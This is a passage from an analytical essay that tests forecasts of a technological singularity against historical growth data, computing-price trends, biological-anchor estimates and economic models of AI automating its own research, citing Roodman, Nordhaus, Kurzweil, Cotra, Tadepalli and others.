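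The growth-rate check that showed the doomsday equation was failing also applies to Roodman's projection. His smooth curve for gross world product reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two values imply an annual growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the years left until 2047. For 2026 that is between 8 and 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades. This gap doesn't refute his full model, which allows for periods of slow growth, but population growth also fell below the rate implied by the doomsday equation long before its population curve visibly failed.

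### How good the early figures are

All these curves rely on figures for periods when few people kept counts. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim, made by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

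Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that he believed economists had not yet analysed. He found that the best-grounded datasets were "at least weakly in tension with the hypothesis". He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he thinks a one-off change, which would give no reason to expect another, explains this at least as well as a trend going back ten thousand years.

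The early evidence for accelerating growth is fragile, because changing one population estimate can reverse the trend. If the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 231 million in the year 1, population doubled about every 1,700 years in between. If it then doubled once more by 1500, the doubling time fell slightly, to 1,500 years, and growth seems to have sped up. But if the figure for the year 1 should have been one and a half times as large, the doubling time was about 1,550 years before that date and 3,600 years after it, which means growth slowed.

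In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely accepted this point about the data between the years 1 and 1500, but he still preferred the theory of continuous acceleration. He argued that the figures after 1500 are better and show growth speeding up, and that a model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero would lead to a singularity. This is mathematically correct, but allowing any positive B makes the hypothesis harder to reject and doesn't make the early figures more reliable.

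The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* finds a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems fair. Predicting a particular year is much harder to defend, because the year depends on B, the exponent relating the growth rate to the size of the economy. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's figures, finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would put B near 1 rather than at Roodman's 0.55.

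### Looking for signs in the present economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2017) worked out what an economy approaching a singularity should look like, then searched American statistics for the signs. He used no ancient data. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace the other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and raw materials. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that it takes up a growing share of their costs, and the fastest-improving part of the economy gradually becomes most of it. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the scarce inputs limit growth no matter how much chips improve.

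Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labour force and information capital that improves by 10 percent a year. In the simulation, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though the owners of capital end up with nearly all the income.

He first checked consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest took slightly smaller shares of people's budgets, which slows overall growth by about 0.1 percent a year. In his model, shifts in demand could speed up growth, but a singularity would have to come from production, for which he had six tests.

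| Test | Why it matters | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Machines must be able to replace workers, not only assist them | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Accelerating output should appear here first | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Income should shift from workers to machines | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
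| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Information capital should pile up | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | It should eventually be nearly all of it | Yes, though the share of computers themselves fell in the latest period |
| Is faulty measurement hiding rapid growth? | Better technology should still raise productivity in the industries that use it | No broad rise through 2014 |

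For the two positive signs, Nordhaus calculated how long the trend would take to reach the level expected in a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach its threshold. He called such projections "clearly a primitive exercise", and a straight-line projection is poorly suited to dating a process that is supposed to accelerate. The rise in capital's share may also partly reflect housing or measurement errors.

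Nordhaus's 2021 paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* concluded that the singularity is "not near". That was sound for the economy he measured, but his data end by 2015, before the present generation of AI. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, has later figures for one of his signs. Between 2002 and 2024, American economic growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. These figures show no acceleration, though they are a rough substitute for his second test because they cover total growth rather than productivity.

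An approaching singularity might also barely show in national statistics until shortly before it arrives. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth, and a year or two later it would add 10. Someone who applied Nordhaus's tests a few years before that point could find almost no sign of it. The tests are therefore better evidence that a singularity has not begun than that it is a century away.

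### Checks on a fitted curve

The most useful check is to fit the curve to data from before some cutoff and compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. Roodman did this repeatedly. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of his simulations. The model also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, even after he gave it the intervening data, while all four of his data points since 1990 were lower than it predicted. If the model were right, the results should scatter evenly instead of running high in one period and low in another.

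Von Foerster and his colleagues offered something like this check. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against their own date of 2026, so the exercise shows that the fitted date became more stable as the data accumulated but does not test whether doomsday would come.

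Another check is to refit the curve with different start and end dates. Von Foerster began with the time of Christ, Kremer went back a million years, and Roodman chose 10,000 BCE, partly because earlier figures are even more conjectural. If the predicted year changes a lot when the start date moves, the choice of data is producing it. The end date matters just as much. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* covers the years 1 to 1973, so it leaves out nearly all of the slowdown in population growth that began after 1968. Even a hyperbola that fits that period well needs a separate test on the half-century since.

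A forecaster should also compare the curve with the alternatives: an exponential, an S-curve, a series of exponentials, and a single jump. A good fit proves little by itself because, as Roodman points out, any curve fits the data if the forecaster can dismiss every miss as random noise. Random misses should fall on both sides of the curve without a pattern. If an S-curve levels off in 1950 and the population keeps growing, every later population figure lies above the curve, which means the curve has the wrong shape. The forecaster should prefer an alternative with more adjustable numbers only if it fits noticeably better.

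Readers should also check the axes of any chart. Roodman's most striking graph places 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 at equal intervals, which puts all of economic history close to a straight line. He chose 2047 because his model had already produced that year. On this scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from the line, and so would a slowdown lasting decades.

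### Whether growth can go on accelerating

The remaining check is to ask what would keep the growth rate rising. Roodman gives an example with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People can then invest four times as much, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Output grows faster than the inputs because everyone can use the same technology at once. Standard growth models, such as Robert Solow's, avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output.

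Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended when richer societies stopped having more children, and income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that new ideas become harder to find. In the models he considers most plausible, even exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population.

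Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers. A richer economy could buy more computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas could make it richer still, without waiting for the human population to grow. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

Falling birth rates don't rule out a singularity if computers can do the research, but that possibility doesn't support the old dates. Von Foerster's 2026 and Roodman's 2047 are based on data from centuries in which people did all the research. A feedback loop in which computers do the research could be faster or slower, or might never start. Its timing would depend on when AI can do research with little human help and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Historical population and output figures don't measure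 the first and provide only indirect evidence on the second.

Even a repaired feedback loop would run into physical limits. Inventions take time to spread, and Roodman thinks this rules out infinite output but not an enormous increase. When he added natural resources to his model and let the economy use them up, output rose sharply and then collapsed.

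## Testing dates drawn from computing power

Ray Kurzweil gets his dates of 2029 and 2045 from the falling price of computation. He estimates how much computing a human brain does, works out when $1,000 will buy that much, and argues that the software will be ready in time. Other forecasters have used versions of this method, both before and since.

### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. The law describes this progress as a series of S-curves, and Kurzweil counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

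His data are the speeds per $1,000 of cost of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), offers a model of why the doubling time shrinks. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use:

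V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, but unlike a hyperbola, the curve has a finite value in every year. The model assumes that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which knowledge grows, however much people already know. If that rate were instead proportional to the square root of computing power, and spending stayed constant, W would grow only as the square of time.

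Fitted to the twentieth-century machines, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys come to

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The rest of the argument is mostly multiplication.

1. A brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection makes 200 calculations a second. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which Kurzweil lowered to 10¹⁶ in 2005.
2. On the formula, $1,000 buys that much around 2023.
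3. Brain research yields working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, so a computer passes the Turing test by 2029.
4. Ten billion brains make 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s the world produces about that much new computing capacity every year.
5. In the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new capacity is a billion times that of all human brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity and dates it to 2045.

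AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the last two steps and questions the threshold of a billion. The number comes from dividing $1 trillion by $1,000, and nothing in the argument ties it to a change in human affairs. Kurzweil held that matching humanity's capacity would not expand intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity. Someone who disagreed could use his figures to date the singularity to the early 2030s.

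The formula doesn't quite give 2045 either. It puts $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second at around 2049, as acknowledged in the appendix. In 2045, the same $1 trillion would buy about 24 million times humanity's capacity, well short of a billion times.

### How far errors move the dates

The brain estimate is very uncertain, and critics often attack it. The appendix gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a simulation that captures the details of every neuron, a thousand times the figure Kurzweil uses. But when computing grows exponentially, a tenfold underestimate delays the forecast date by only 3.3 doublings, and a thousandfold underestimate delays it by 10.

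| If matching a brain takes | Delay with an 18-month doubling time | Delay on Kurzweil's own curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times more computation | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 times more | 15 years | 9 years |
| 1,000,000 times more | 30 years | 16 years |

Kurzweil is right that his estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude without moving the date very far. Delaying it by half a century would take an error as large as the ten-billionfold one that some participants at Vinge's 1992 workshop suspected.

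The dates depend more on the doubling time, which on Kurzweil's curve falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2045. If computing had started from the formula's value for 2000 and then doubled every 18 months, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2033 and of all human brains in 2083.

Actual progress was slower than that. In a 2022 study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the last threshold would not be reached until after 2130. Chips designed for AI have improved faster on the simpler arithmetic that AI uses, but Kurzweil's forecast required the doubling time to shrink, and by the 2022 study's measure it grew.

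Slower growth in computing per dollar weakens the 2029 date less than the 2045 date. A company that wants one very capable system can make up for 20 missing doublings by spending $1 billion on computing instead of $1,000, which buys a million times as much. Kurzweil's 2045 singularity depends on how many such systems the world can afford, which is determined by the price per brain.

### The chart of historical milestones

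In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also argues that computing belongs to a much longer acceleration. He plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on a chart with logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line. The gap between milestones shrinks from about two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the Web.

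A chart of the gaps between major events against how long ago they happened can look straight merely because people list recent events more finely. Suppose a historian picks one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million, and so on down to ten years. The gaps are 9 billion years, 900 million, 90 million and so on, which form a straight line on logarithmic axes whatever happened in between. The half of the chart above the diagonal must also be empty, because the gap between two past events can't be longer than the time since the first one. Few points lie far below the diagonal because nobody lists two Cambrian events that happened ten years apart.

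Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choice of events, and shows a similar line based on fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. But everyone who compiled those lists was looking back from roughly the same point in time. Two of the fifteen are attributed to the physicist Theodore Modis, who then condensed the lists into 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil also plots these milestones, but they are not independent confirmation because they come largely from the same lists.

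Modis rejected the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from the milestones. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. He also disputes Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. Modis argues that if the process follows an S-curve, a quantity at its apparent knee can grow only about another hundredfold.

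The data are too weak to support Modis's forecast either. His method treats all the milestones as equally important, so the Cambrian explosion counts for as much as the invention of zero and decimals. His S-curve, based on only 28 events, also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life.

The writer Kevin Kelly objected that a chart like Kurzweil's would make a singularity look near at any date, and cited a version extended by the blogger Kevin Drum. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can only be extended when time is on a linear scale. He also conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere, so its knee is not a mathematical feature. He used "knee" to mean the point at which growth becomes large enough to transform society. He wrote that the chart shows only that change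 has accelerated.

His dates don't depend on the chart, because he draws them from computing power. But without the chart, he has much less evidence for his claim that a general law guarantees the next S-curve.

### From hardware to ability

Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he described the software as the more controversial part. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier mocked that part as a "Deus ex Machina". Kurzweil replied that he had a specific plan, which was to work out how the brain operates and copy its methods.

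Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain-scan databases were both doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this progress into years or compared it with progress in hardware. There is no trend to extend, so the step from hardware to ability is much weaker than the estimate of the brain's computing power. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that Kurzweil confused collecting data with understanding them.

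Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves developed the best-known version of this criticism in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they thought the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect human-level AI by 2045. Their "complexity brake", quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is the idea that the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it, because closer study reveals more variation among neurons.

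Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that the two men cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. In one of those arguments, he calculated that the genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, so the brain's design must be about a billion times simpler than the brain. The genome's size limits how long that design can be, but a short design can still be very hard to understand. An adult brain also contains a great deal that was learned rather than specified by the genome.

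Kurzweil also accuses researchers of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that they are too absorbed in present difficulties to see how fast their tools will improve. In 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome wrongly doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. Linden counters that although sequencing became exponentially faster and cheaper, understanding of genetics grew slowly.

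Both sides misjudged how AI would advance. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscientists would not work out how every region of the brain operates by the mid-2020s. But engineers built capable systems without first understanding the brain, by training large artificial neural networks on text, and the complexity brake does not apply to that method. Kurzweil had mentioned it in 2001, when he suggested that computers could learn by reading the world's literature, though he called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario".

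### Moravec and the biological anchors

The roboticist Hans Moravec used computing trends in this way before Kurzweil wrote about the law of accelerating returns. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations per second, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Ten years later, he compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated 100 trillion. He expected cheap machines to reach this higher figure in the 2020s, sooner than he had forecast for the lower one, because computers had improved faster than he had assumed.

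Supercomputers passed both of Moravec's figures before 2010 without becoming intelligent. They had not yet reached Kurzweil's higher estimate, but the result is still a reason not to treat a date for hardware as a date for AI.

In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly asked what it takes to run a brain. Cotra's anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, to all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between these were estimates for neural networks of roughly the brain's capacity. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and added forecasts of hardware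 prices, better algorithms and spending.

Her lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the cost of a given training result halves every 15 months and budgets do not rise, that gap takes about 70 years to close, so her forecast depended heavily on how she weighted the anchors. Her median was about 2050, but two years later, in 2022, she moved it to about 2040, which shows how provisional the first date was. She published the change and her reasons for it.

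Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the computation used by brains or by evolution is very weak evidence of how much an artificial design will need, since nobody knows how efficient its algorithms will be. He cited Moravec as an earlier example of the same approach failing. Later measurements support part of this objection. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement fourfold. Halving every eight months reduces it about 180-fold, and even halving every 14 months reduces it about twentyfold.

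If that rate applies to transformative AI, Cotra's original date was too late. The rate does not show which anchor is right, or whether enough computation would produce transformative AI at all.

### A forecast of a plateau

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, start from a picture of history similar to Kurzweil's but reach the opposite conclusion. They describe AI as a series of overlapping waves, each of them an S-curve. The size of a wave at time t is a/(1 + e^(−(t−m)/w)), where a is its ceiling, m is the year of fastest growth and w sets how long it lasts. They fitted three waves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this fit, the present wave grows fastest around 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040, unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to the number of AI papers gives similar dates.

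These counts don't measure the systems' ability. A system that can barely finish a sentence counts the same as one that can prove theorems. If companies built fewer but much better systems, the curve would flatten while AI improved faster. The data also stop in 2023, before the year in which the fitted curve grows fastest. At that stage an S-curve still looks much like an exponential, so the ceiling is largely a guess about a slowdown that had not yet appeared.

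The fit is less decisive than Jin and colleagues suggest. Their wave model easily beats a plain exponential, but on the total number of systems it barely beats the log-periodic power law, a formula from the study of financial bubbles in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. The wave model scores 168.55 and the power law 168.88 on a standard measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better. The wave model does better on other measures and on the academic systems alone, but the main dataset hardly distinguishes a coming plateau from a coming critical date.

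A plateau in this wave would not refute Kurzweil either, because he also expects each S-curve to flatten before another replaces it. The fitted ceilings for the three waves are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Using those numbers to predict an even larger fourth wave would be about as justified as forecasting that none will arrive soon.

Measured progress in AI ability did not slow in 2025 or 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, was about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The last rise was about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend since late 2024.

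This is a poor test of the plateau, though, because the model predicts hardly any slowdown yet. Its fitted values put growth in mid-2026 at 95 percent of the peak rate, which is indistinguishable from no slowdown. The rate then falls to 68 percent of the peak at the start of 2030, 30 percent in 2035 and 10 percent in 2040. Progress in the early 2030s will be a much better test if researchers measure ability and don't just count systems.

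### What more computation has bought

Kurzweil was right that more computation would bring more capable AI, which many of his critics doubted. Better algorithms and more data also contributed. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. Companies then trained far larger models, which could write programs and solve mathematical problems that earlier models could not.

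Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. A doubling of computing per dollar every two and a half years accounts for only about 1.3-fold growth a year, so most of the increase came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. That growth depends on investors' willingness to keep paying, which Kurzweil's formula for computing per dollar leaves out.

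The scaling results also don't show when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers can use them to predict how much a model's error will fall with ten times the computation, but not which tasks the larger model will be able to do. They have generally had to train the model and test it to find out.

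## Testing forecasts that AI will speed up its own development

Good's claim that self-improving machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a trend in hardware. Economists have since written the argument as an equation, in which an explosion follows only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Several groups have tried to measure which is growing faster, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on the share of their research that AI does.

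### When a feedback loop accelerates

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. In a standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = cR^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time the software level doubles.

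While people do the research, better software does not increase R. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, which gives

(dA/dt)/A = kA^(λ − β)

where k is another constant. This is the equation behind the population and output curves, with λ − β in place of B. Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. AI can therefore keep improving itself forever without an explosion. As Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains, the world economy already turns some of its output into new inputs, but that alone does not make it accelerate. Each doubling also has to take less time than the one before.

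Doubling A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5, and A reaches infinity in the formula after about 46 months. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and A never reaches infinity.

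| Improvement in software | Time if λ = 1.2 | Time if λ = 1 | Time if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (2 doublings) | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

The three cases differ by only about two months over the first two doublings, so someone who watched for the first year could easily mistake one for another.

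Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, so 1.2 is only for illustration. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5 gives the same ratio. But with those values the doubling times shrink more slowly, and the formula takes about 90 months to reach infinity instead of 46. So even an exact estimate of the ratio would not be enough to date an explosion.

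### What the formula leaves out

AI research needs chips, both to run the AI systems that do the research and for experiments and training. It also needs data and, so far, people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these as a possible bottleneck. The simple formula includes only research effort, so it cannot show what happens when another input runs short.

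When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can get. Computer engineers know a version of this limit as Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project becomes only about 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise that to only about 1.7. Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026, when human code review became the constraint as its AI model Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

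AI might also cause a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level programs that use half of a chip's capacity. AI can at most double their efficiency, however good it becomes at improving them. After that, progress depends on the parts of the system that AI is worse at improving.

There must also be a limit to how much software as a whole can improve, and the distance to that limit is one of the main assumptions in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* If software could improve only a thousandfold, growth in the accelerating example would stop after 35 months, and software would never become infinitely good. Most of the improvement would have come in the last two years.

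People can also decide to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how AI was speeding up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the returns are 1 if doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency. A software intelligence explosion requires returns above 1.

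Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort, λ/β, by dividing the growth rate of software (A) by the growth rate of effort (R), both in logarithms. This works if software improves at a steady rate while effort grows, because the extra effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so R^λ grows as fast as A^β.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that a feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues (2024) had found less support for this using computer chess. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected the published figures and added his own.

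| Estimate by | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |

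Most central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill think all the work so far, including their own, relies on flawed data and models, and they want experiments instead. One flaw probably biases the estimates upwards. Researchers often measure effort by counting staff, but AI companies were also buying far more chips for experiments. If those chips produced part of the progress, each additional researcher contributed less than the estimates suggest.

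Tadepalli also objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

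He estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. He bases the first figure on software becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. A 7 percent reduction would put this figure below the threshold. He bases the second figure on the increasing length of tasks that AI can complete and an assumption about how research time is spread across short and long tasks.

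Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, and only the capability condition held in another 37 percent. He says that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. When he sorted the simulations by that rate, none of the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. The estimates of the rate in his sources range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

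### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles: training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They find possible ways around both. In particular, they note that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, test whether cognitive work can replace computing power in research. Like Nordhaus, they use the elasticity of substitution. They assume that an AI exists that can do everything a human researcher does, and that the number of chips is fixed.

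If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips with more careful experiments, and growth accelerates when λ exceeds β, as before. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits total research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are, and growth can accelerate only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

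If the elasticity is exactly 1, the returns to research have to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff account for about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If labour's share of research spending is similar, the returns have to exceed about 3, which is more than any central estimate in the table.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used many more chips per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. That value would allow an explosion. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed more chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but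 this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would rule out an explosion.

The data are not enough to determine which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption is a serious problem for the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. It affects the first version less, but that version does not allow for the possibility that useful experiments get larger as the models do.

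Eth and Davidson's workaround also depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better algorithms let them run more experiments. If ideas have to be tested at the size of the newest models, the larger tests use up the computing power that better algorithms save. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in 2025. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. The rest would have been much smaller without larger training runs.

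This doesn't prove that progress would stop if companies stopped getting more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because their companies were scaling up. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. He also gives reasons to doubt it: ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits can slow progress, and extra computing power has brought disappointing gains in some fields.

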